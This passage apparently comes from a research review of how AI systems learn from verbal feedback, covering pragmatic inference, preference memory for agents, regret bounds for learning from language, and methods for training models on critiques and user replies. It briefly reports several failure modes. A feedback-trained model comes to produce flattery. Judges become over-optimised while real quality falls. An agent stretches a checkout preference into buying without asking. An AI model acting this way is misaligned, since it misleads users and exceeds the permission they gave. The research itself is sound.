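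In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4.

| Model | Usual inference with Pia | Usual inference with Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.1 |

Both the choices and the drop in confidence concern incomplete instructions. On complete ones, all three models stayed confident and accurate with both speakers, so they didn't treat Lisa as unreliable in general. Keeping the usual inference with Lisa isn't necessarily a mistake, because it is right a third of the time and a random guess at the missing colour or height may well do worse. The confidence ratings are therefore better evidence than the choices of whether a model has stopped relying on that inference, and Claude's ratings hardly changed.

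People who did the same task lowered their confidence more than any model did. Some people kept making the usual inference but trusted it less, while others began to guess. Gemini treated Lisa as unreliable and then treated Pia the same way, which was unusual among people.

The second experiment replaced the ratings with a chance to ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question deducted 5. Asking therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right without it is below 75%. A builder who has learned the difference between the speakers should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia anything.

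| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy | Implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% | 225 |

The scores in the last column follow from the reported averages. Perfect play would earn 340 points over the 40 instructions. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had tracked the speakers best, asked almost no questions, while Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.1 but lost so many points by asking questions that it scored lower. None of the three models used what it had learned about Lisa to decide sensibly when to ask.

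The human comparison is weaker for questions, because participants in the confidence experiment gained nothing by asking them and faced no explicit penalty. Half the participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered. They asked on 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, so they distinguished between the speakers more than the models did.

The models' explanations afterwards were that Lisa had left out more information than Pia. Both had left out the same amount, but they differed in whether the gaps could be filled from context. A reward learner that makes this mistake may request longer instructions from an owner when it should draw fewer conclusions from the short ones.

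An explicit listener could adapt quickly if its designers included the right kinds of speaker. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that a speaker is like Pia, whose omissions it expects to be predictable 95% of the time, and a 10% probability that the speaker is like Lisa. One failed inference raises the probability of the Lisa type to 60%, and a second raises it to 95%. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) proposes a listener of this general kind. It estimates how each partner usually expresses a message and how reliably they stick to that, then uses these estimates to decide how literally to take an utterance.

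### When one remark shapes later tasks

In the block game, a wrong inference spoils one structure and the correct answer appears immediately, but a reward learner may carry the mistake into every later task. This is a practical form of Milli and Dragan's worry about robots that assume they are being taught. The owner may not notice where the mistake came from, because she never said what the robot inferred. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) notes that language-model agents already tend to make assumptions early in a conversation that lead to poor results.

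This problem is common when users correct coding agents. "Clean temporary files before finishing" sounds like a permanent rule, but other corrections may apply only to the current project. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides whether a correction should last and where it applies, then stores it as a rule with conditions and exceptions. If the scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. Choosing the scope resembles inferring the horizon, but the system has a language model interpret the conversation instead of calculating what users with different intentions would have said.

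This caution avoids some false inferences. The system also bases every rule on the user's own words and removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it. This works when the rule reflects what the user said. But if the system has read too much into her words, she has no reason to retract a rule she doesn't know about.

Agents may also understand a correction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues took 19 tasks from one person's history with coding agents and checked whether six models followed that person's known preferences. Without any reminder, the models passed 31.6% of the checks. A standard memory system raised this to 42.5%, and putting the preferences in the prompt as plain rules raised it to 55.0%. Adding an explicit scope and automatic checks raised it to 70.1%. Since the models failed 45% of the checks even with plain rules in the prompt, a model that doesn't act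 on feedback hasn't necessarily misread it.

In larger tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate on one benchmark was 39.2% with the system, compared with 81.5% with the best competing memory system. Giving the agent all the learned rules as plain text lowered the rate to 58.7%, more than half of the improvement. Showing only the rules relevant to the task lowered it to 55.5%, and checking and revising the agent's work accounted for the rest. The learned rules therefore helped on their own, but the tests don't separately measure how well the system judged how broadly each correction was meant to apply.

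*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing interpretation by varying how people express a preference. The study used 100 fictional users who either state a preference directly, mention it in passing, hint at it through rhetorical questions or metaphors, or reveal it by describing experiences over several conversations. Models then answered a question for which the preference mattered, and another language model graded the answers.

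Scores fell as preferences were expressed less directly, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other models' scores changed less, possibly because those models rarely used the preferences in any form. Multiple-choice questions overstated the models' ability, since a model could sometimes answer correctly by picking the option that stood out.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models extend a preference to a new area. For example, someone who wants cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products. Models did worse on these questions than on the original preferences. But when reminded to consider the user's past preferences, several weaker models scored higher on these questions than they had on the original preferences without a reminder. Those models could apparently make the connection but didn't do so without the reminder. The users and conversations were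 synthetic and each result comes from a single run, so the study is better evidence that indirect expression makes the task harder than it is of how often models misunderstand real people.

Extending a preference may also not always count as success. The person with the cosmetics may care about her skin but not about floor cleaner. A good learner would treat the wider preference as a guess and drop it after she chose an ordinary product. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, existing preference benchmarks reward agents for following a preference more strongly, and none gives credit for correctly declining to apply one the agent used to hold. In one of its examples, a user's liking for fast checkout gradually becomes permission for the agent to buy things without asking.

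## How much an utterance can tell a learner that a number cannot

Reading extra meaning into a user's words is worth the risk only if words give a learner more than a score would. Suppose somebody has picked a ten-digit code of 0s and 1s, and a learner has to guess it. If the learner hears only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out just one of the 1,024 possible codes, so it may guess wrong up to 1,023 times. If the person names the wrong positions, the learner can change those digits and get the code by its second guess.

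Information theory measures the difference in bits. A learner gains one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying the code takes ten bits. A list of the wrong positions provides all ten at once, while the first "wrong" provides about 0.001 bits because the learner was almost certain to hear it.

This comparison overstates the advantage of language, because "right or wrong" is a very crude score. If the person instead reports how many positions are correct, the learner can change one position at a time and keep the changes that raise the score, which takes at most ten wrong guesses. A number from 0 to 1,023 could encode exactly which positions are wrong, but the learner would have to decode it as a message rather than maximize it as a score.

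Words can also give less information than a number. Suppose the person says "good" if at least half the positions are correct and "bad" otherwise. For a first guess, the number of correct positions gives 2.7 bits on average, and the word gives just under one. If the learner then changes one position, the word will usually stay the same whether or not the change helped.

### A reward the learner never sees

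In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2026), Xu, Nie and colleagues turn this comparison into a general theory, first circulated in 2025. Their learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions. Each action earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it. The learner receives only feedback, drawn from an unknown probability distribution that depends on the action. As in the mushroom tests, the measure of success is regret, the reward lost to worse choices.

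The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward for every action and the feedback the learner would get. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe a user who enjoys recent fantasy films. The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set and that the learner can work out the rewards from any hypothesis. It doesn't assume that the learner can predict the feedback, because Xu and colleagues consider language too difficult to model accurately.

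The learner has a verifier, a function ℓ(a, u, h) that compares feedback u on action a with hypothesis h. It returns 0 if the two are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, which can catch a mistake but can't prove that a program is correct. When a robot's owner says "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", the verifier penalizes the hypothesis that she enjoys having the robot there, but not any hypothesis that her remark leaves open.

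The last assumption is that feedback is unbiased, meaning that no hypothesis has a lower average penalty on the feedback than the true one. Individual remarks may mislead the learner as long as they don't consistently favour a false hypothesis.

### How long the learner can still be surprised

A problem is harder when feedback on earlier actions leaves the rewards for later ones uncertain. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about the reward for that one. This measure extends the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learners that see their rewards.

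With "right or wrong" feedback, the ten-bit code has a dimension of 1,023. When the feedback names the wrong positions, the dimension is 1, because only one hypothesis fits after the first guess.

Formally, an action a can still surprise the learner after actions a₁, …, aₙ if there are two hypotheses h and h′ for which

Σ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, u, h)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε², but |r_h(a) − r_h′(a)| > ε

Here E averages over the feedback that h′ would produce for action aᵢ, and ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets on that feedback. The first condition means that h fits the feedback almost as well as possible even if h′ is true. The second means that the two hypotheses give action a different rewards r, and ε sets how large a difference matters. Every action in the longest list must pass this test for the same threshold, which can be ε or larger.

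Xu and colleagues calculate the dimension for a reasoning problem in which the learner must find a hidden sequence of L correct steps, with S options for each. The learner earns a reward only if every step is correct. The last column gives the approximate dimension for ten steps with four options each.

| Feedback | Dimension grows with | Ten steps, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | S to the power L | 1,000,000 |
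| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 10 |
| The whole correct sequence | Constant | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes from learning where the mistake is. Giving the full answer looks best partly because the learner faces the same problem every time, unlike the mushroom forager. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to changing situations, but this table doesn't cover those.

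### When words are at least as good as rewards

Xu and colleagues prove that the transfer eluder dimension is no larger than the ordinary one if feedback is "discriminative". Feedback is discriminative if, whenever two hypotheses disagree about an action's reward, the verifier can use the feedback to tell them apart by a margin that grows with the disagreement. Feedback that contains the reward along with other information meets this condition.

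The "good" and "bad" feedback on the ten-bit code doesn't always distinguish hypotheses that imply different rewards. Suppose the reward is the share of correct positions, and one hypothesis implies that a guess has six correct positions while another implies nine. Both predict "good", so the verifier can't separate them. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which presents a method for training language models on critiques as well as scores, concludes in its theoretical appendix that critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards. That conclusion depends on defining critiques as feedback that distinguishes any two hypotheses with different rewards.

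The main theorem concerns an algorithm called HELiX. After each piece of feedback, it discards the hypotheses whose average penalty is clearly above the lowest. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward under any of them. That action either yields the high reward or is likely to produce feedback that counts against the hypothesis that predicted it. The check for agreement avoids needless exploration. If a robot is unsure whether its owner minds it being in the hall, but every remaining hypothesis favours the living room, it can go there without finding out.

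After T steps, the regret is at most of the order of

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. (The full bound also has smaller logarithmic factors.) The average loss per step therefore approaches zero, but slowly. Halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times for standard methods that see rewards. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to how little they assume about the verifier, and they recover the faster one when the penalty is a squared error. So even when words make d smaller, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will do better with words than with rewards over every length of time.

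The dimension can also overstate the difficulty. If feedback names the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards for the others, the dimension can be infinite, even though HELiX solves the problem after one piece of feedback.

### Battleship and Minesweeper

To test HELiX, Xu and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three hypotheses each turn, propose the best action for each, and score every action under every hypothesis. As a baseline, the same model wrote one hypothesis and acted on it. The model had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships in Battleship or to uncover every safe square in Minesweeper. HELiX earned more total reward than the baseline in both games, and a version without the check for agreement did worse than the full algorithm.

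HELiX also used 4.0 times as many tokens as the simpler method in Battleship and 3.7 times as many in Minesweeper, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. The experiments did not compare feedback in words with a scalar reward in either game, so they test the algorithm but not the claim that words are more informative.

They also don't test the verifier separately, because the language model was simply told to write hypotheses that fit the feedback. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the candidates at about 96% of steps. This is encouraging, but in one printed example the model looks for a ship two cells long, although the game as described has only ships of three, four and five cells. The feedback came from the rules of the game, so it was much easier to interpret than an owner's remarks.

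### Searching for the requirement behind a complaint

A complaint often names a requirement that also applies to options the learner hasn't tried. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* uses this in an algorithm called TRACE, which assumes the user has a few fixed requirements from a known list of candidates. Without ever seeing a reward, the learner tries to find a set of requirements strict enough that any option meeting them will satisfy the user.

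TRACE searches a tree in which each branch adds one requirement to those already accepted. To test a new requirement, TRACE produces outputs that satisfy it and all the accepted ones, then observes the feedback. It rejects the requirement after one contradiction and accepts it after a fixed number of rounds without one. If the feedback names a missing requirement, TRACE tests that one next rather than accepting it immediately.

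In one run, a simulated user wanted television sports programmes from the 1980s. TRACE first tried films, and the user's complaint ruled them out after one round. It then tested television, the 1980s and sport for 15 rounds each and accepted all three. So 45 of the 46 rounds went on confirming correct requirements while the user repeated the same comments, which few real users would have the patience to do.

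The analysis compares two versions of TRACE. The first uses feedback only to detect contradictions and otherwise chooses candidates at random. With n candidates and k true requirements, it needs at most about n · ln(2k/δ) tests to succeed with probability 1 − δ. The second also uses the requirements that the user names. If each informative complaint reveals a missing requirement with probability at least p, this version needs at most about (64/p) · (k + ln(4/δ)) tests, which doesn't depend on n.

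The limit on the number of tests grows more slowly with named requirements than with random search, but it starts much higher. For a film recommender with 36 candidates and three requirements, a 95% chance of success takes at most 173 tests by random search and 473 with named requirements, even if p = 1. The limit with named requirements becomes the lower of the two only at around 99 candidates. It is therefore useful only for long lists, and evidence for an advantage on short ones has to come from experiments.

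That evidence is fairly strong. In versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three hidden colours, random search needed an average of 9 tests with nine candidates and 51 with sixty, and its success rate fell from 100% to 74%. With named requirements, TRACE needed 4 and 18 tests and succeeded at least 99% of the time. TRACE still needed more tests with sixty candidates, probably because a guess reveals the right colour less often when there are more colours, which lowers p.

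In the film task, TRACE with named requirements satisfied 73% of simulated users within 20 recommendation lists and 86% within 60. The best methods that prompted a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with the same information reached 42% and 48%. But TRACE made no calls to a language model and worked with outputs already restricted to match its requirements, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of testing. A better comparison is a method that used the same decoded feedback but accepted every named requirement immediately. The table shows how often each method's final list satisfied the user when the experimenters replaced some of the named requirements with wrong ones.

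| Share of named requirements replaced | TRACE | Immediate acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Testing is useful only if the system recognizes contradictions reliably. In the main experiments, TRACE used hand-written rules that matched the simulated user's sentence templates. When Qwen3-4B judged contradictions instead, success in the version without named requirements fell from 51% to 12%. Even a system that knows the requirements may fail to meet them. On 50 travel-planning problems, TRACE identified all the user's stated requirements about equally often with two language models (84% and 86%). However, only 16% of one model's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of the other's.

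### What the guarantees require of the speaker

Both theories require relevant feedback. Random remarks make the transfer eluder dimension infinite, and a user who never discusses the problem gives TRACE no useful information.

Xu and colleagues' learner needs the speaker to be truthful only in a limited sense. It can cope with random errors but not with consistent ones. If the true hypothesis always gets a penalty of up to Δ more than the best-fitting one, the guarantee allows a loss of order √Δ at every step, however much feedback the learner receives. With Δ = 0.01, that loss is about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reviewer who calls poor work "okay" out of kindness causes this kind of error if the verifier interprets "okay" literally.

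TRACE's guarantees are stricter about false contradictions, because they assume that the user never contradicts a correct requirement and the system never detects a contradiction where there is none. If TRACE mistakenly detects a contradiction in 5% of rounds, a correct requirement has only a 46% chance of surviving 15 rounds. Once a requirement is rejected, TRACE won't try it again until it has accepted a different one.

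Xu and colleagues also assume that the same action always draws feedback from the same distribution. The teachers in the object-collecting game broke this assumption when they shifted from description to praise. Xu and colleagues outline a version for feedback that changes over time or comes from an adversary, but leave its guarantees to future work.

Selective feedback can mislead TRACE even when everything the user says is true. For example, if TRACE has wrongly inferred that the user wants films from the 1980s, and the user complains only that there are no comedies, TRACE treats the silence about the decade as acceptance. If the user mentions the wrong decade in one round out of five, the mistake has a 4% chance of surviving 15 rounds. If the user mentions it in one round out of 20, the chance is 46%. The guarantees therefore assume a minimum chance that the user will object to a wrong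 requirement. The experiments removed feedback at random, which is much less harmful than a user always leaving out the same complaint. Even with half the messages missing, TRACE found an acceptable list at some point for 93% of users, compared with 95% when it received them all.

The guarantee for named requirements also assumes that every wrong candidate conflicts with what the user wants. That is true of release decades, since a film can't come from both the 1980s and the 1990s, but not of genres, because a film can be both a comedy and a drama. TRACE also doesn't handle a user's milder preferences, since it looks for fixed requirements and doesn't learn how much one feature is worth compared with another.

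### What the speaker could have said instead

A verifier that only checks for contradictions does not account for what else the speaker could have said. If a robot's owner tells it "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen," she may object to its presence only in the kitchen or everywhere. Her statement is consistent with both hypotheses, so the verifier can't rule out either, however often she repeats it.

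Now suppose that, in line with Grice's maxim of quantity, the first owner would choose this sentence 80% of the time and the second only 20%. A pragmatic listener that starts with even odds would assign an 80% probability to the speaker being the first owner after one such remark, and 98% after three.

Xu and colleagues' theory has room for this inference, because the penalty doesn't have to be zero whenever a remark and a hypothesis are compatible. If a speaker model gives every possible remark a probability of at least 1%, the penalty could be

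ℓ(a, u, h) = −ln P(u | h, a) / ln 100

which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for remarks that a speaker would be less likely to make. If the speaker model is correct, the true hypothesis automatically has the lowest average penalty, so the feedback is unbiased. The verifier could then also learn from politeness and from silence, provided the speaker model covers them.

A pragmatic listener can draw the wrong conclusion if its speaker model is wrong. Suppose both owners mention the kitchen equally often because they keep finding the robot there. After three complaints from the owner who dislikes the robot's company everywhere, the pragmatic listener assigns 98% probability to her minding only the kitchen, and it sends the robot to join her in the living room. The verifier that only checks for contradictions would rule out neither explanation.

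## Training language models on feedback in words

Suppose a user asks a language model to summarize a business plan, then replies, "Nice summary, but too long, and I asked for the risks first." To train the model on this reply, developers can turn it into a score, attach its tone to features of the summary, infer what the user wants, or train on the words directly. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) arrange such methods in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* by how much they compress the feedback, from keeping the full critique to reducing it to a single number.

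### Four uses of one remark

The usual approach is a score. A second language model acts as a judge, reads the remark and returns, say, 0.6. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each from its score R:

A = (R − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

If four summaries score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the last has an advantage of −1.34, so GRPO makes it less likely. As *H²SD* (2026) points out, every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets an update of the same size, so training discourages the parts the user liked as much as the padding. The score records the user's overall verdict but not the reasons for it. With enough summaries to compare, the model can still learn that shorter ones score better, but only by trial and error, even though the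 user said so outright.

The sentiment regression from the object-collecting game would split the remark at its commas and score each piece separately, so it would distinguish liking the summary from disliking its length. However, the method needs a feature for where the risks appear. If its only related feature is how much the summary discusses risks, and it scores "I asked for the risks first" as negative, it will infer that this user wants to hear less about risks.

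A pragmatic listener would ask why the user chose these words over others. She complained about length and order but not about accuracy, so the content was probably fine. "I asked for" refers to her earlier instruction, so the order may matter only for this summary, while the complaint about length could apply to later ones too. "Nice summary" may just be polite. This approach preserves the most of her meaning, but it requires knowing how likely users with different preferences are to make each remark, and nobody has those probabilities for ordinary conversation.

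Training directly on the text of the feedback requires no list of features or preferences, and it keeps every word. But it gives developers no explicit estimate of what the user wants. If later summaries are shorter, for example, developers can't look up whether the model has inferred a lasting preference or a one-off request. That inference depends on how the language model already understands such remarks.

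### Learning which answers earn which remarks

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, propose a "feedback-conditional policy". They train a model to reproduce the answer that drew a particular remark, then ask it for an answer that would draw a good one. The model's target is

P(y | x, u) ∝ π(y | x) · P(u | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, u the feedback, and π(y | x) the original model's probability of writing that answer. Suppose the original model writes a short summary 20% of the time and a long one 80% of the time. A reviewer calls 50% of the short summaries and 5% of the long ones "clear and concise". Given that remark, the probability that the summary is short is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04), or 71%. A model that has learned the formula will therefore write a short summary 71% of the time when asked for a "clear and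 concise" one.

This is Bayes' rule again, but it infers which answer drew the remark, whereas a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker wants.

In the first, offline stage of training, the original model answers many prompts and a reviewer comments on the answers. Luo and colleagues put each comment in front of its prompt and train the model to reproduce the answer the comment describes, whether the comment is favourable or not. In the second, online stage, they put a favourable comment in front of each prompt, collect the model's new answers, and have the reviewer comment again. They then train the model on each answer with the comment it actually received. If the model is given "correct and clear" but the reviewer calls its answer "muddled", the model learns to associate that answer with "muddled".

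Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable comment u⁺, the target is also the solution to a reward problem:

maximize E[ln P(u⁺ | x, y)] − KL(new model ‖ original model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original model's. The other term is a scalar reward, the log-probability of praise, although the algorithm never calculates it. The method therefore favours answers likely to please the reviewer, even though it doesn't assign a number to each remark. Asking for "nice" rightly changes nothing if the reviewer says "nice" about everything, but it will make the model produce flattery if the reviewer says it mostly about flattering answers.

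### How the feedback-conditional policy compares with scores

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either 251,000 maths problems or questions from many subjects. For each answer, GPT-5-nano wrote a casual comment like a user's, a professional review, and a score. The main experiments used the professional reviews.

The two scalar baselines were rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trained only on correct answers, and GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests and three general reasoning tests.

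| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In the offline stage, training on correct answers alone did better than training on comments. After both stages, the feedback-conditional policy was 0.3 points ahead of the best scalar method on each set of tests, which is effectively a tie. Varying how many prompts the model answered between updates changed its maths average by 3.4 points, and plain GRPO did better on two of the five maths tests.

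The feedback in this comparison was fairly well matched, because the same model wrote both the comments and the scores from the same instructions. Both approaches also reached their best accuracy within about 30 online steps. But plain GRPO had no offline stage, so a fairer comparison is with the version that first trained on correct answers. The feedback-conditional policy beat that version by 1.6 points in maths and 0.3 points in general reasoning.

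The title's "without scalar rewards" is also too strong. Luo and colleagues needed an answer key for the offline stage, because they kept only problems with both correct and incorrect answers and took one of each. They used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. Because the tests used maths problems, which have right answers, they couldn't show much about whether comments are better at conveying what a person wants.

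On one maths test, the model scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one, so it had learned to write bad answers on request without losing the ability to write good ones. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% after the favourable comment. The same comments hardly changed the accuracy of an ordinary instruction-trained model.

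When the favourable comments in Luo and colleagues' training included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, got more of that praise, and learned to write even shorter ones. Training became unstable, and they had to remove comments about length. A person who says a summary is too long doesn't want it cut to three words, but the training loop had no way to represent how short the summary should be.

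### Reassessing an answer after the user replies

Most users never write reviews, but many reply to what a model has written. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on those replies with a method called self-distillation policy optimization. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a prompt x with y, and the user replies with u.
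2. The method shows the model the prompt again, together with u and an instruction to use this future message as a guide. It doesn't ask for a new answer, but calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token of the old one.
3. It makes tokens whose probability has risen more likely in future, and tokens whose probability has fallen less likely.

The advantage of token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = ln [π(yᵢ | x, u, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

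In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method then penalizes the unwanted explanation after "YES". In the business plan example, suppose the model opened the summary with "Revenue", a word it had a 20% chance of writing there. If that chance drops to 2% after the model sees the complaint about the risks, the token gets an advantage of −2.3. A useful sentence later on may get an advantage near zero, whereas GRPO would have penalized both equally.

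Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 user replies. The conversations came from a curated set, roughly 3% of a larger collection, consisting mostly of exchanges in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. The users were responding to answers from older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, rather than from the models being trained. The table gives scores for one of the four, Qwen3-8B, including a version trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random.

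| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but mostly consistent. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Training it to imitate the old answers instead cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' replies, not from the answers.

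The experiment shows that replies contain something worth learning, but without a scalar-reward baseline it doesn't show that words work better than scores extracted from the same replies. A comparison is feasible, since *WildReward* (2026) learns scalar reward models from people's everyday conversations with language models.

The method adapted faster to single users. A simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and over 95% after 200. When the experimenters reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Putting a full description of the user's taste in the prompt worked no better than this training. But these users were unusually cooperative, because they were instructed to comment briefly, only on the answer, and only about the preferences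 in their profile. The same language model also simulated the users and judged the results.

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect their method to rewards by assuming that users choose replies by an exponential rule, like the one in earlier speaker models, and that the model updates on each reply exactly by Bayes' rule. The average advantage of an answer then equals its reward for the user minus a normalizing term. They call these assumptions idealized. The result is also limited because the normalizing term depends on the answer. If one answer is better than another by the same amount whatever the user says next, that difference appears in both terms and cancels out, so it does not affect the objective.

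### Critiques alongside a reward

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, keep the scalar reward and add critiques. During training, the model makes an attempt, reads a critique, and tries again. The deployed model gets no critique, so its first attempt has to be good. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly teaches the model to revise well, which usually does little to improve its first attempts.

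Their self-distillation variant trains the model to produce the revised answer immediately. Each revised answer is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are correct, each revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would give each a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. When critiques are useful, all eight revisions are often correct. With a 95% success rate after the critique, this happens 66% of the time.

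The model writes its revisions after seeing the critique, so in theory each revision needs a correction for how unlikely it would have been without the critique. Song and colleagues found that this correction made training unstable, and they got better results without it.

Their feedback-prediction variant trains the model to write the critique itself. Training maximizes the usual reward over both attempts minus λ times the error in predicting the critique, where λ sets how much the prediction counts. The idea is that a critique of a failed attempt contains far more information than the attempt's reward of zero. Their analysis suggests that a model that succeeds with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to get a reliable signal from rewards alone, or about a thousand attempts on a puzzle called Binary Matrix, where the original model succeeded 0.1% of the time.

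The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, which is about 30 times as large. The table shows first-attempt results on seven of nine tests. Writing scores are out of ten.

| Test | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
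| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both variants beat both versions of GRPO on all nine tests. The advantage is very large on two of the puzzles and modest in maths, with AIME gains of about one problem out of 30. On Binary Matrix, GRPO did nearly as well once it could make a second attempt, so the new training objectives added little there.

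The methods in these comparisons don't receive the same information. The critic can explain a solution that the small learner would never have found, so part of the gain probably comes from the larger model's knowledge. GRPO with two attempts is a better baseline than single-attempt GRPO because it also receives the critiques. The methods also differ in computation per problem, since critiques and second attempts require extra computation.

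Song and colleagues ran an ablation that comes closer to isolating the effect of the words. They replaced each critique with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct and left the rest of the self-distillation unchanged. The model did clearly worse on both logic puzzles and maths, so the content of the critique mattered as well as the chance to try again. Measuring how much of this benefit comes from putting feedback into words would require a critic no more capable than the learner.

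Training a model only to predict critiques isn't enough. Luo and colleagues tried this with brief comments from GPT-5-nano, and the model's average maths score fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues' version still uses the reward to train the model to solve the problems.

### Words that train the judge

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) is the closest match on data, and it uses words to improve the score instead of replacing it. Ye and Benton train a cheaper judge on comments from an expert whose judgements are good but expensive, then use the judge's scores to train the model. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert, and Qwen3-8B was both the judge and the model trained to write short stories.

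Training can over-optimize the writer, so that the judge's scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of the stories falls. Ye and Benton trained one judge to reproduce the expert's full written assessment and another to predict only the expert's score, with the same amount of expert data. After every update, the score-only judge failed within 200 training steps. The judge trained on full assessments was much more robust, and the writer trained with it improved as much as one trained directly on the expert's scores, with a third as many expert judgements. In a smaller experiment, judges trained on the comments alone did as well as judges trained on both comments and scores.

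The data was matched in this comparison, but the judge trained on text reasoned in writing before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. The benefit may therefore come partly from extra computation. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice and used a language model in place of the human expert.

Their upper limit was a writer trained directly on the expert's scores, with up to about 100,000 judgements. When an expert can score everything, a plain number works very well. Words mainly help to get more out of each judgement when judgements are scarce.

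### Where scores do as well or better

Reward models that write out their reasoning don't always outperform scalar models, which give only a score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models that write out their judgements improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. The advantage of written reasoning may therefore depend on having a large enough model.

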